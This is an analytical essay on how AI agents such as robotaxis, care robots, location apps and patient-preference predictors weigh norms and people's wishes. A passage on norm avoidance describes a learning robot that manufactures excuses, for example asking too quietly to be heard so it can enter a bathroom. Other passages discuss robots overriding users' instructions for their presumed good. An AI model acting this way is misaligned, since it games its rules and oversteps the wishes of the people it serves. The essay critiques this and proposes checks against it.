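Suppose the blocked robotaxi's rules put the nearby person first, the passenger second and lane markings third. If it can steer round the man at no risk to him by crossing a solid line, it does, because this breaks only the lowest-ranked rule. With the rules ranked, the designers did not need to decide how many line crossings would be as bad as frightening one passenger.

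The ranking works less well when reversing has a 5 percent chance of hurting somebody. If the top rule measures expected harm, staying scores 0 and reversing scores more than 0, so the car stays even if the passenger is certainly under attack. It would stay even if the risk were one in a million. The designers could treat very small risks as zero, but they would have to choose a threshold, which is a kind of weight.

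### Letting stakeholders argue

The planners and rulebooks treat each norm as applicable. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes a design in which whether a norm applies can be disputed. An agent acts, and a program called the judge then decides whether it has violated a norm. The agent learns by trial and error to avoid actions the judge marks as violations.

The judge contains a model of each stakeholder, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. It uses facts about the situation to work out which arguments each stakeholder would make about a norm, and which arguments attack others. An argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if arguments that stand defeat all its attackers. If the norm itself stands and the agent has not complied with it, the judge returns −1. Otherwise it returns 0.

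In the thesis's taxi example, one norm forbids speeding and another forbids stopping on the road. To illustrate with invented arguments, suppose a taxi stops on the road because its passenger feels sick. The passenger's model supplies the argument that illness is a good reason to stop, which attacks the norm. The police model supplies the argument that there was a lay-by 50 metres ahead, which attacks the excuse. No argument attacks the one from the police model, so the norm stands and the taxi has violated it. Without the lay-by, the excuse would succeed.

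The design builds on earlier work by Neufeld, in which an agent learns to estimate the reward each action will bring and the number of violations it will lead to. The agent discards actions whose expected violations exceed a limit and picks the most rewarding of the rest. If every action exceeds the limit, it keeps those with the fewest expected violations. Merely counting violations would be of little help to the blocked robotaxi if both norms remained in force. Staying and pushing forward would each break one norm, so the agent would choose whichever brought more reward.

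The experiments in the thesis tracked the agent's reward and number of violations as it learned in several simulated taxi environments. Simulation suits the method because the agent has to commit violations to learn from them.

The advantage over weights is that people can follow the reasons. A passenger who reads that her excuse failed because there was a lay-by can dispute whether there was one. She would have much less to dispute if she were shown only a total of 104.

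But the judge's rule for tied arguments is troubling. If two arguments attack each other, the judge checks whether a higher-ranked stakeholder supports one of them. If this does not settle whether the norm stands, the judge treats the norm as defeated and finds no violation.

Suppose a norm forbids a nurse robot to give medicine to a patient who refuses it. One argument is that the patient lacks decision-making capacity, and another is that she has it. If neither argument defeats the other, the norm no longer applies and the robot may give the medicine. This reverses the presumption in English law that a person has capacity. A designer could fix this by keeping the norm in force when the arguments are tied, at least when it protects a person's refusal.

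### Breaking a rule for a good reason

Ramanayake and Nallur, who study the ethics of elder-care robots, discuss the "bathroom dilemma". A robot has to watch over an elderly resident, but she does not want it to follow her into the bathroom. If she stays there unusually long, she may be lying injured on the floor or just having a long bath.

A robot that weighed norms would go in eventually. Suppose the harm of intruding on her is 20 and the harm of leaving her injured is 1,000. Going in is then better once the chance of an injury passes 2 percent. But the robot should knock first, because knocking does almost no harm and is much more informative than a clock. If she answers that she is fine, she has also renewed her instruction. If she does not answer, the robot should go in or fetch a carer.

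The robot would then break her instruction as she gave it, though probably not what she meant by it. Most people who ask for privacy in the bathroom would still want help if they fell and broke a hip. But a resident who had said "Stay out even if I fall" would have foreseen the emergency. If she had decision-making capacity when she said it, the robot would need a much stronger reason to go in than its own estimate of her interests.

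Ramanayake and Nallur call this behaviour pro-social rule bending. The rules generally apply, but an agent may depart from them in particular cases. In elder-care simulations they published in 2023, a robot that could bend rules protected values such as autonomy better without sacrificing the residents' welfare.

Van Riemsdijk, Jonker and Lesser (2015), in *Creating Socially Adaptive Electronic Partners*, suggest that an agent should consider a norm's purpose before deciding whether to follow it. Their example is a tracking system that alerts a parent when a child leaves a permitted area. The other parent comes home early and takes the child shopping. The alert is meant to keep the child safe, and the child is with a trusted adult, so the system could choose not to send it and spare the first parent some anxiety.

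That reasoning can fail if the system's information is incomplete. If the parents had separated and a court had restricted the other parent's contact with the child, the first parent would urgently want the alert. Failing to send it could be disastrous, which is far worse than the few minutes of worry an unnecessary alert causes. The system could send a message that the child has left the area with the other parent, which would serve the purpose of the rule in either case.

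An agent that breaks a norm for a good reason may still have obligations afterwards. Sifakis holds that when an agent breaks a norm for a more important goal, the norm still applies and the action remains prohibited. But in the Pinocchio design, a successful argument defeats the norm, so there is no violation. If the robot has broken a norm that still applies, it should tell the resident that it came in and why, and the care home should look for a way to avoid doing so again. If the norm had lapsed, the robot would have no reason to report anything. Sifakis's view seems better for norms that protect a person's wishes, because the resident has lost some privacy even if the robot was right to go in.

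### Who sets the weights

In most of these designs, the person at risk has no say in the penalties or weights. Tummala and Inclezan expect specialists in the field and in ethics to set the penalties, and the car's controllers decide whether to switch on emergency mode. A passenger like Sherman Watson, whose attackers climbed on his car, could not have declared an emergency himself. Kasenberg and Scheutz require someone to specify the weights in advance. The Pinocchio design includes a model of the user, but someone else may have built that model and decided where the user ranks.

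Weights are hard to judge one at a time, so designers could explain them better as exchange rates. The vacuum robot's weights mean that it would accept damage 200 times, or interrupt 8,000 conversations, to prevent one injury, which most people would probably find reasonable. With a weight of 300, the blocked robotaxi will endanger the man outside if it estimates a more than one-third chance that he is an attacker. Passengers and pedestrians could usefully debate that threshold without knowing the mathematics, although combining their answers is a separate problem.

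The total penalty also depends on how designers divide up the rules. Tummala and Inclezan's car incurs a separate penalty for each rule an action breaks, so splitting one rule into two can double the penalty for the same behaviour. Anyone who checks the weights should therefore check the list of rules too.

An agent that may break norms for good reasons could find a reason for almost anything. If its goals are valuable enough, they can outweigh any norm with a finite penalty for violation. A learning agent can also create the circumstances that allow an exception. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which a program earns its reward without doing what the designers wanted. For example, a care robot that may enter the bathroom whenever the resident doesn't answer could learn to ask so quietly that she never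 hears, giving it an excuse to enter every time. The thesis proposes ways to discourage this and tests them in cases that differ in whether the agent or an outside event defeats the norm, and in whether the agent could have reached its goal without any violation.

Designers can ask the same two questions about any system that makes exceptions: did the agent create the circumstances for its excuse, and was a harmless alternative available? If the answer to either is yes, the excuse deserves little credit. It also helps if the evidence comes from a source the agent cannot influence, such as a separate microphone that measures how loudly the robot asked. Explicit norms make these checks easier because the system can record which norm it broke, what it expected to gain and its estimate of how likely the danger was.

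Some norms, such as the ban on treating a capable patient against her will, should not be weighed against other goals. If a medical robot assigned a penalty of 100 to overriding her refusal and a value of 1,000 to her survival, it would always override her to save her life. A penalty of 2,000 would prevent this only until somebody raised the value of survival above it. Her refusal should instead limit which plans the robot may consider.

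The proof by van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues gives designers a reason to write such limits as bans. An agent can always obey any number of bans at once by waiting, but absolute duties to act may clash. The proof assumes that waiting changes nothing. This is roughly true of a robot holding a syringe beside a patient who has refused an injection, but a car at 60 miles an hour keeps moving while it waits. Absolute bans for cars therefore have to be fewer and narrower, such as a ban on deliberately driving at people.

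## Weighing the values of several people

The planners in the last section use one set of weights chosen by a designer. Elessar, the framework that Ajmeri and colleagues illustrated with a location-sharing app, gives each affected person a separate set of weights and looks for an action that is fair to all of them.

### How Elessar chooses an action

Every Elessar agent has one primary user, the owner of the phone, and may have other stakeholders, such as people who are with that user. The agent keeps one model of these people's goals and values and another of the situation, including the place, who is present and the available actions. A third model contains the norms, which are commitments or prohibitions, and the penalties for breaking them. People's preferences can change with the situation. For example, Frank cares more about recognition than privacy at a maths competition.

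The agent can break its norms. It scores each action against each person's values, taking into account whether the action complies with the norms and what penalties might follow. Harold's ban on publicly revealing his location therefore affects the decision only through these scores.

For each value, the agent finds the best and worst numbers that any available action would produce. An action's shortfall on that value is

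weight × (best − actual) / (best − worst)

which ranges from zero to the full weight. If every action does equally well on a value, the shortfall is zero. The agent then calculates three scores for each action, and lower is better for all of them:

- S is the sum of all the shortfalls.
- R is the largest single shortfall.
- Q = k × (S − lowest S) / (highest S − lowest S) + (1 − k) × (R − lowest R) / (highest R − lowest R)

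The setting k lies between 0 and 1. At 1 only the sum matters, and at 0 only the largest shortfall does.

When Frank meets Harold in Times Square, the app can share their location with everyone, with their common friends, or only with Frank's mother, Grace. Ajmeri and colleagues consider four values for each man: pleasure, privacy, recognition and security. Four of the eight have the same number whatever the app does, so they drop out. The other four are:

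| | Frank's pleasure | Frank's recognition | Frank's security | Harold's privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Share with everyone | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Share with common friends | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Share with Grace only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

With k at 0.5, these numbers give the following scores:

| Action | Shortfalls | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with everyone | 0 + 0 + 0.5 + 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
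| Share with common friends | 1 + 1 + 0 + 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Share with Grace only | 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

Sharing only with Grace has the lowest Q. Its sum is a third of the way from the lowest to the highest, and its largest shortfall is the lowest of the three, so Q is 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.17. Telling everyone would have ranked best on the sum alone, or on Q with k above 0.75.

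### How secure Harold's privacy is

The app protects Harold partly because of how it defines the worst case. R is the largest loss on a single value, although Ajmeri and colleagues describe it as the worst-case regret of an individual. Frank loses 5 points in total across three values if the app shares only with Grace, while Harold loses 4 points on one value if it shares with everyone. If R were based on each person's total loss, the app would tell everyone where Harold was. As defined, R favours people who care intensely about one thing over people who lose a little on several.

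This feature comes from VIKOR, the method that Elessar adapts. *Compromise solution by MCDM methods* (Opricovic and Tzeng, 2004) describes VIKOR as a way to rank options on conflicting criteria measured in different units. Elessar treats each value of each person as a criterion, so Frank's three values enter the formula as three separate criteria, with nothing to show that they belong to one person.

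The result also depends on a threshold, h. The agent takes the action with the lowest Q if the next-lowest Q is at least h higher, or if that action also has the lowest S and R. Otherwise it may take any action whose Q is within h of the lowest. Sharing with Grace has the lowest Q by 0.33, but not the lowest S. Ajmeri and colleagues do not give h for this example, but Opricovic and Tzeng set it to 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of options, which is 0.5 for the three options here. With that threshold, the app could choose to share with everyone, against Harold's explicit prohibition.

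Dividing by the range also exaggerates small differences. If sharing with everyone or with friends lowered Harold's privacy only from 1.5 to 1.49, his shortfall would still be 4.

The weights must also mean the same thing for different people, or adding them makes no sense. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) thought that comparing different people's satisfaction was meaningful. To compare his satisfaction with yours, he would ask how satisfied he would be in your position, with your biology and life history. He admitted that people often get this wrong because they know too little about each other. A phone app that asks Frank and Harold to rate their values on a common scale has even less information, and their ratings don't show whether Harold's 4 reflects a stronger feeling than Frank's 2 or just a different way of using the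 scale.

### Tests on simulated students

To test Elessar, Ajmeri and colleagues surveyed 58 university students, 81 percent of them men, about their attitudes to privacy. The students chose who should see their location in eight situations, including a graduation ceremony, a hurricane and a visit to a bar with a fake ID. The researchers then simulated a society of 580 agents, ten for each student. The agents moved between the eight places for 2,000 steps and chose each time to share their users' location with everyone, friends, companions or nobody.

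The researchers compared Elessar with three simpler strategies, which followed only the primary user's preferences, the most restrictive policy, or the policy most people wanted. In a society with mixed attitudes to privacy, the scores were:

| Strategy | Average experience | Worst experience in an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 |
| Majority | 1.276 | −1.154 |
| Primary user only | 1.226 | −1.138 |
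| Most restrictive | 1.065 | −1.554 |

Elessar's average was only about 2 percent higher than the majority strategy's, but the worst experience under Elessar was half as bad as under the next-best strategy. Elessar also improved the worst experience in societies made up mostly of cautious, careful or relaxed users. Among relaxed users, the majority strategy had a slightly better average, 1.387 against 1.383.

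The most restrictive strategy did worst on both measures. People do not always need privacy. For example, one student caught in a hurricane with family wanted everyone to know where they were.

Ajmeri and colleagues call Elessar's improvements over all three strategies large, based on the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. For a gain of 0.029 to count as large, the standard deviation must be below about 0.036. That is far too small to be the variation between people's experiences, so it is presumably the variation over time in the average for the whole society. A typical user might not have noticed the gain, even though it was consistent.

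A simulation like this can show that the formula reduces the worst losses without lowering the average much, as its designers intended, but not that the students would have been happier with the app. The researchers set the numbers for how much each student would gain or lose, and used them both to choose actions and to score the results. The app's decisions affected no real people. In a field trial, researchers could ask people whether they minded what the app had shared, and ask those who lost out whether they thought the decision was fair.

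### An invented example: a refused operation

Elessar's designers meant it for everyday decisions and did not test it on medical ones. The numbers in this example are invented. A woman with decision-making capacity refuses an operation that would probably save her life. Her son and the clinic want her to have it. Keeping his mother has a weight of 4 for the son, and preserving life has a weight of 3 for the clinic. The weight of her control over her own body varies in the table. Each option satisfies each value either completely or not at all, so every shortfall is either zero or the value's full weight.

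| Weight of her control over her body | Operate | Accept her refusal | Choice when k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | S = 3, R = 3 | S = 7, R = 4 | Operate |
| 5 | S = 5, R = 5 | S = 7, R = 4 | Tie |
| 8 | S = 8, R = 8 | S = 7, R = 4 | Accept her refusal |

With a weight of 3, she loses on both the sum and the worst case. With a weight of 5, she wins on the worst case but loses on the sum. When each option wins on one measure, Q is k for accepting the refusal and 1 − k for operating, however close the sums are. The clinic operates if k is above 0.5 and accepts her refusal if k is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the agent may do either.

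Her weight of 8 protects her only if few relatives disagree with her. If she also has a daughter who disagrees as strongly as the son, the sum for accepting the refusal rises from 7 to 11 and the result becomes a tie, even though her body and her reasons haven't changed.

She cannot always solve this by giving her refusal the highest possible weight, because her son can do the same. If they both choose 10, the largest shortfall is 10 for either option. The formula for Q then divides zero by zero, and a programmer would probably count that part as zero and use only the sum to decide. The sum would be 10 for operating and 13 for accepting the refusal, so the clinic would operate.

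Adding an option that nobody wants can also change the result. Suppose her weight is 5 and k is 0.6, so the clinic would operate. Someone then adds a discredited operation, which she also refuses and which would not save her. It has an S of 12 and an R of 5. Because the highest S is now 12, accepting her refusal has a much better S by comparison, and its Q falls from 0.6 to 0.17. The Q for operating stays at 0.4, so the clinic now accepts her refusal. Opricovic and Tzeng acknowledge that adding an option can change the ranking, and suggest fixing the best and worst number for each criterion in advance. That would not help here, because the discredited operation leaves those numbers unchanged.

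### A veto instead of a weight

According to *Extended VIKOR method in comparison with outranking methods*, VIKOR's developers assumed that compromise is an acceptable way to resolve the conflict. This is reasonable for location sharing, where Frank can tell only his mother, but not for surgery, because there is no acceptable halfway point between operating on a woman and leaving her alone.

Lowering k does not give her a veto, although Opricovic and Tzeng describe settings below 0.5 as decisions "with veto". When her weight is 3, the operation scores better on both S and R, so she loses at every setting of k. With a real veto, the agent removes the operation before scoring the options, so no combination of weights can lead to its selection.

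Once the woman's veto has ruled out some options, scores that include the son's and the clinic's values can still help the agent choose among the rest. For example, if she would accept comfort care either at home or in a hospice near her son, the agent could weigh her slight preference for home against his wish to visit every day.

The mother's veto depends on her having decision-making capacity. If she lacks it and left no valid refusal, someone else has to decide. Even then, her son's wish to keep her shouldn't count as a separate weight against her, because a proxy's own preferences have no place in the decision.

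Elessar's worst-case term is based on the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which favours the arrangement that is best for whoever is worst off. Harsanyi reports in a postscript that Rawls did not intend the principle for decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi thought this was a poor defence, because he saw no reason why moral principles should change with the number of people involved. A doctor with one dose of a scarce drug must choose between the patient who would benefit most and the sickest one, and a country allocating its medical staff faces the same choice for hundreds of thousands of people.

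Harsanyi has a good point about scarce drugs, but another part of Rawls's theory fits a refusal better. Rawls gave people's basic liberties absolute priority over their economic and social interests, so no amount of benefit could outweigh them. If refusing an operation is such a liberty, it does not belong in the sum. Harsanyi also objected to this kind of priority, arguing that rigid rules give the wrong answer in many important cases. He asked who could tell a poor country that no economic gain, however large, would justify any loss of civil liberties, however small.

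His objection is a reason to keep a veto narrow. A patient with a dangerous infection who refuses isolation puts other people at risk, and an absolute veto would give their safety no weight. The objection is weaker against the woman's veto, because most of the harm from her refusal falls on her. A utilitarian could even support her veto as a general rule. Harsanyi argued that people value freedom from excessive moral demands, and that a utilitarian moral code should take this into account. People presumably also value knowing that their relatives can't outvote them on whether a hospital operates on them.

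Even narrow vetoes can lead to results that everyone likes less than an alternative. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen defends a theorem that no rule for group decisions can do three things at once: let people decide certain personal matters for themselves, follow any preference that everyone shares, and work whatever people's preferences are.

Suppose a care home has one flu jab left for two brothers, Tom and Ben. Tom would prefer that nobody has it, but he would rather have it himself than let Ben, who is frail, have it. Ben would most like Tom to have it, but would rather have it himself than have it wasted. If each decides about his own body, Tom refuses and Ben gets the jab, even though both would have preferred Tom to get it. A machine that followed this shared preference would inject Tom after he had refused. The care home should put Tom's refusal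 first and tell him that Ben will have the jab otherwise, since Tom might then change his mind.

A veto of this kind applies only to what others do to a person's body, so it would not have let a robotaxi passenger order the car to push past an attacker. It would give more weight to protecting the attacker in front of the car than to the passenger's request to leave. A passenger could use it only to refuse something, such as being driven any further.

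### Norms that several people accept

An agent does not need weights where people agree. In *Multi-user Norm Consensus*, Serramia, Criado and Luck (2024) propose a way to find such agreement and turn it into norms. They imagine a robot in the common room of a nursing home, where some residents like music and others prefer silence. As people come in, their phones could send their preferences to the robot, which would work out what everyone present accepts.

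Each person marks an action in a given context as appropriate or inappropriate, or leaves it unmarked. Approval of an action in a general context carries over to more specific contexts unless the person has made an exception. In the main example, three colleagues share a meeting room with a smart assistant. Anna approves of sharing files but not voice recordings, Ben approves of sharing files, and Claire approves of sharing anything if the assistant notifies her.

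The program first records that Ben's approval of files includes voice recordings and that Anna's does not. It then searches for the most general combination of contexts that all three accept. The resulting norm permits the assistant to share files other than voice recordings if it notifies the users. None of the three stated this rule, but it follows from what they said.

The search is fast enough to use during a meeting. Serramia and colleagues tested their program on 4,200 artificial problems, each with five users and 100 contexts, and it took an average of 0.04 seconds to find each point of agreement. The slowest problem had 7,612 such points, which would take about five minutes at that rate, but they think no real group would have so many.

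The method is less useful when people disagree, because it then produces no norm. Anna objects to sharing voice recordings and Ben does not, so the assistant is neither permitted nor forbidden to share them. Whether it shares a recording of Anna's voice then depends on its default.

The woman who refused an operation would be in the same position, since her son approves of it. If the machine may do anything that no norm forbids, her refusal has no effect. If it may do only what a norm permits, it may not operate, but her son's disapproval could also block pain relief that she wants. Neither default gives the patient the final decision, so a designer would have to add that rule separately.

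Serramia and colleagues mention that a large group could require agreement from a set number of people instead of everyone. This rule would suit music in a common room, where one resident should not be able to silence it forever, but it would be wrong for the operation, where the son and the clinic could outvote the patient two to one. A care robot could first apply vetoes over people's own bodies, then look for agreement, and use weights like Elessar's only for the disputes that remain, such as what music to play.

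### When a community's norms and values drift apart

Norms that everyone in a community accepts may not suit people who join later. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, propose that communities of people and machines should monitor whether their norms still suit their members. They define equilibrium as a match between a community's norms and its members' values, so that people can follow the rules without acting against what they care about. Their examples of mismatch include a vaccination rule that outlasts the pandemic and a strict mask rule that most passengers ignore.

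To restore equilibrium, the organisation can revise its norms, or the members can reflect on their values and perhaps change them. The proposal is a research agenda and presents no built or tested system. Its open problems include how to measure a mismatch, how large it must become before something changes, and how fast norms can change without causing confusion. According to the proposal, high compliance proves little, because people may obey a norm only out of fear of the penalty.

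Such monitoring could have helped with implanted defibrillators. The devices stayed on unless somebody raised the subject of deactivation, yet most of the patients or families in Goldstein's study who discussed it chose to turn the device off. A hospital that compared its default with these choices would have seen the mismatch and could have revised its norms years before professional guidance changed.

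Correcting a mismatch by changing the patients' values would be more troubling. The proposal includes influencing members' values, although it also aims to preserve autonomy and states that some disobedience can be good for a community. A clinic could treat a patient who keeps refusing blood transfusions as a source of misalignment and prompt her to reconsider after every refusal. One conversation to make sure she understands the consequences is good practice, but a machine that raised the subject every day would pressure her.

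Measuring the mismatch for a whole community also means combining different people's values, which again raises the problem of how to weight them. Few patients refuse transfusions, so an average across all of a hospital's patients would barely change even if the staff overrode every refusal. The hospital should therefore count overridden refusals separately and investigate each one.

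## How an agent finds out what people want and which norms apply

A care robot can honour a patient's veto only if it knows the patient has refused. An agent can learn about wishes and norms in four ways. The user can tell it, it can infer a wish from what similar users want, a program can predict what a silent patient would have chosen, or a model can identify which norm applies in a scene.

### Being told

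People keep changing their instructions. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) gives the example of Karli, who tells an AI agent not to share her medical records. After she marries, she lets it tell her husband which prescriptions she takes. After she has children, she tells it to share her health conditions with them.

The agent records the time of each statement, the situation it applies to, the behaviour it covers, and whether that behaviour is obligatory, optional or forbidden. When somebody asks for information, the agent uses all the statements to work out whether Karli would now allow it to answer.

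If Karli has said nothing on a subject, the agent needs a default. Olson and colleagues suggest forbidding sensitive acts, such as sharing personal data, until the user allows them, and allowing simple acts, such as walking, until the user forbids them. When the default is to forbid, a permission overrides a conflicting ban only if it was given later and is no broader than the ban.

| Earlier statement | Later statement | What the agent may share |
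|---|---|---|
| Do not share my medical records | You may tell my husband my prescriptions | Her prescriptions, with her husband only |
| You must share my health conditions with my children | Do not share my medical records | Nothing |
| Do not tell my husband my prescriptions | You may share my medical records | Everything, except her prescriptions with her husband |

This works well for people who add exceptions one at a time, but less well for people who repeat themselves. Suppose Karli argues with an insurer and tells the agent again not to share her records. That ban is now her latest statement and covers everything, so it cancels the exceptions for her husband and children, even though she may have been thinking only of the insurer. The agent could avoid this mistake by asking whether the exceptions still apply.

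Olson and colleagues built the method into SocialBot, a chat program that remembers what its users like and whom it may tell. They tested it on 1,536 artificial dialogues, and it gave the expected reply in every one, but they had chosen the expected replies themselves. In one dialogue, Plato says that he likes juice and soda. He tells the bot not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then adds that it may share his juice preferences. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the expected reply is that the bot can't say. Many listeners would have taken Plato's second remark as an exception to his first. The perfect score shows that SocialBot follows its rule, but checking whether the rule matches what people mean would require tests with real users.

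The method has two further limits that would matter in a hospital. It treats obligations as permissions, so if a patient says "You must call my daughter if I fall", the agent may call her but has no reason to. It also ignores decision-making capacity, so a delirious patient's latest statement would replace one they had made while lucid.

### Inferring a wish from similar users

Many people never state their preferences. Serramia, Criado and Luck (2023), in *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms*, cite research in which people ignored privacy banners 70 percent of the time and clicked on them for privacy reasons only 10 percent of the time. Asking more often can make this worse, because tired users accept whatever the device suggests. Someone in a hurry to see the weather forecast may let the app use their contacts just to dismiss the question.

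Serramia and colleagues propose predicting unknown preferences with collaborative filtering, which online services use to recommend films that people with similar tastes liked. The program expresses each known preference as a number, finds users with similar numbers, and uses their answers to predict the missing ones. In this invented example, the scale runs from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour).

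| User | Keep voice recordings | Share calendar with family | Share location with family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | −0.8 | 0.9 | Unknown |
| Omar | −0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Petra | −0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Quentin | 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.8 |

Omar and Petra gave almost the same answers as Nadia, and Quentin gave very different ones. Omar's and Petra's answers about location average 0.8, so the program predicts that Nadia strongly favours sharing her location.

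The program then turns a strongly negative prediction into a prohibition and a strongly positive one into an obligation. A prediction near zero produces no norm. The program also estimates its confidence, which depends on how similar the other users are to the target user and how many answers they have in common. If confidence is low or the context is sensitive, Serramia and colleagues advise asking the user. They also suggest repeating the prediction from time to time, in case the user's preferences have changed.

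Suppose Nadia is hiding from a violent brother. The program cannot infer this from her answers about voice recordings and calendars. Its advice to ask in sensitive contexts may not help her either, because it would identify those contexts from what users generally forbid. Most people are happy for their families to know their location, so the program would oblige her phone to tell her brother where she is.

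A designer could reduce the danger by letting a positive prediction permit an action but not require it. Nadia might not object to her phone sharing her location with her mother on a particular evening, but that doesn't mean she wants it to do so every time. Some actions, such as revealing where a person lives, probably need explicit consent regardless of the program's confidence in its prediction.

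The proposal includes no test. Serramia and colleagues mention an earlier model that predicted privacy norms for AI assistants with 70 to 80 percent accuracy. An error rate of 20 to 30 percent might be tolerable when a phone decides whether to share a shopping list, but not when a robot decides whether to give an injection.

### Predicting what a silent patient would want

An unconscious patient cannot say which treatment they want, and proxies such as relatives misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases, according to research cited by Sim, Foong and colleagues (2025) in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*. Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey large numbers of people about their background, health, values and experiences, and ask which treatments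 they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would most likely have chosen.

Starke, Schopp and colleagues described the first version built with machine learning in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic facts, a second on data hospitals are likely to have on record, and a third on more detailed information about the person's preferences. The most accurate model was right 70.6 percent of the time, and all three predicted better than the participants' partners.

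People were right about their partner's end-of-life wishes about 58 percent of the time, according to *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, an episode of Code & Cure, a podcast by an AI researcher and an emergency physician. Some said they didn't know. If those answers were counted as wrong, the people who guessed were right more than 58 percent of the time. Talking to each other would probably have helped the couples more than a model, and one of the presenters asked why so few had done so.

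An accuracy of 70 percent also has to be compared with the accuracy of giving the same answer for everyone. If 60 percent of a group want resuscitation, a program that always answers yes is right 60 percent of the time.

Brian Earp, a bioethicist, and his colleagues have proposed a personalised predictor of patients' preferences, called P4. It would be a large language model trained further on the patient's own emails, posts, health records or interviews, so that it could answer questions as the patient would have. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. The evidence so far comes from related systems.

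Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports a test in which GPT-4 was given some of a patient's choices between hypothetical treatments and asked to predict others. GPT-4 was right 70.5 percent of the time. Accuracy was only 53 percent with five sample questions and 64 percent with ten, after which more questions helped little. GPT-4 also did better when the options differed more obviously, which are presumably the cases where a relative needs least help. A later abstract by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, adds that such results come from data in which people's preferences were much alike, and that it is unclear whether the models can predict the choices of individuals who differ.

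*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could learn one person's moral views about who should receive a donated kidney from 20 examples of that person's decisions. The examples improved the models' predictions little or not at all. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples reached 82 percent accuracy, or 76 percent when people could also answer that they were undecided. The examples therefore contained enough information to predict a person's decisions fairly well, but the language models didn't use it.

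Interviews may work better than short lists of choices. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which researchers gave language models the transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 people, then asked the models to answer a general social survey as each person would. The models matched people's answers about 85 percent as often as people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80 percent of their answers, for example, the models matched about 68 percent. Earp and colleagues blur the difference between this ratio and accuracy when they compare a possible "85% accuracy" with that of relatives.

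*P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the developers' web page at NUS Medicine, reports 86.7 percent agreement between participants and an early prototype. The page doesn't give the number of participants or the questions they answered, so the figure is weak evidence for now.

All of these tests involved people who could answer for themselves. Nobody can check a prediction with a patient who has died, and Earp and colleagues note that even a patient who recovers may have changed their mind because of the illness. They suggest testing predictors on people who are close to losing capacity, using only earlier data, which would be more realistic than surveying healthy adults. But *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their treatment preferences unpredictably, so even an exact record of patients' wishes from a few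 years ago would now be wrong for many of them.

### Does a prediction respect the patient's autonomy?

Critics of the original predictor argued that a treatment decision should reflect the patient's own values, and that the preferences of other people of the same age and religion are the wrong kind of evidence. The personalised version was meant to answer this objection. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped build the Swiss predictor, replied that respecting a patient's autonomy means understanding the reasons behind their preferences, which a language model might not do.

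Earp and colleagues answer that knowing whether a grandfather would want treatment in a coma is useful even if nobody knows his reasons. A model could also provide evidence, such as an email in which he wrote that he would never want to live the way a friend's father did after a stroke. His family could then judge how much the email matters.

Marchegiani (2026) objects to this answer in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If the patient wrote such an email, the family can read it and don't need a model to imitate him. If he wrote nothing relevant, the model relies on patterns from its general training data, which is what critics disliked about the original predictor. The imitation is also misleading, since an answer in the patient's style looks personal even when no personal information supports it.

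Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that would find the patient's relevant statements and sort them into those for and against the treatment. It would show each one word for word, with its date, source and context, and the family and doctors would decide what the statements mean. Training a model on the same statements removes much of this context, so a joke in a chat could count as much as a serious conversation with a doctor.

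The argument overlooks the large amount of evidence that falls short of a clear statement. A woman may never have mentioned ventilators but may have complained for 30 years about every doctor, hospital and needle she met. A model might combine a thousand such remarks into a good prediction, whereas a relative would not read a thousand search results. Both tools could also fail completely for some patients. The Ars Technica article *Should an AI copy of you help decide* notes that young people injured in accidents may never have expressed a preference.

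The Swiss results support Marchegiani on a different point. Code & Cure reports that age, sex and similar facts predicted people's answers better than their values or medical history did. If the same holds for personalised predictors, most of their accuracy will come from demographic data, which personalisation was supposed to replace.

Another critic, Schwan, asked whether a predictor should aim for the choice the patient would actually have made or the one that best fits the patient's values. Earp and colleagues favor the second. For example, they do not want the predictor to refuse a drip on behalf of a patient who refused drips only because of a morbid fear of needles.

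That choice gives the predictor a lot of power. A woman who is terrified of needles but understands the consequences can refuse a drip while she is awake. Once she loses consciousness, a program that treats her fear as a distortion could recommend the drip as what she "really" wanted. The published tests could not show whether that was right, because they compare predictions with the choices people say they would make. If she refused the drip in advance, her refusal should stand. Otherwise, her family should at least be told that the program predicted her values, not her choice.

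Some critics would rather spend the money on helping people write advance directives. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of such efforts have had little success, and they cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning influences treatment at the end of life. They also point out that even a predictor no more accurate than a relative would help patients who have no relatives.

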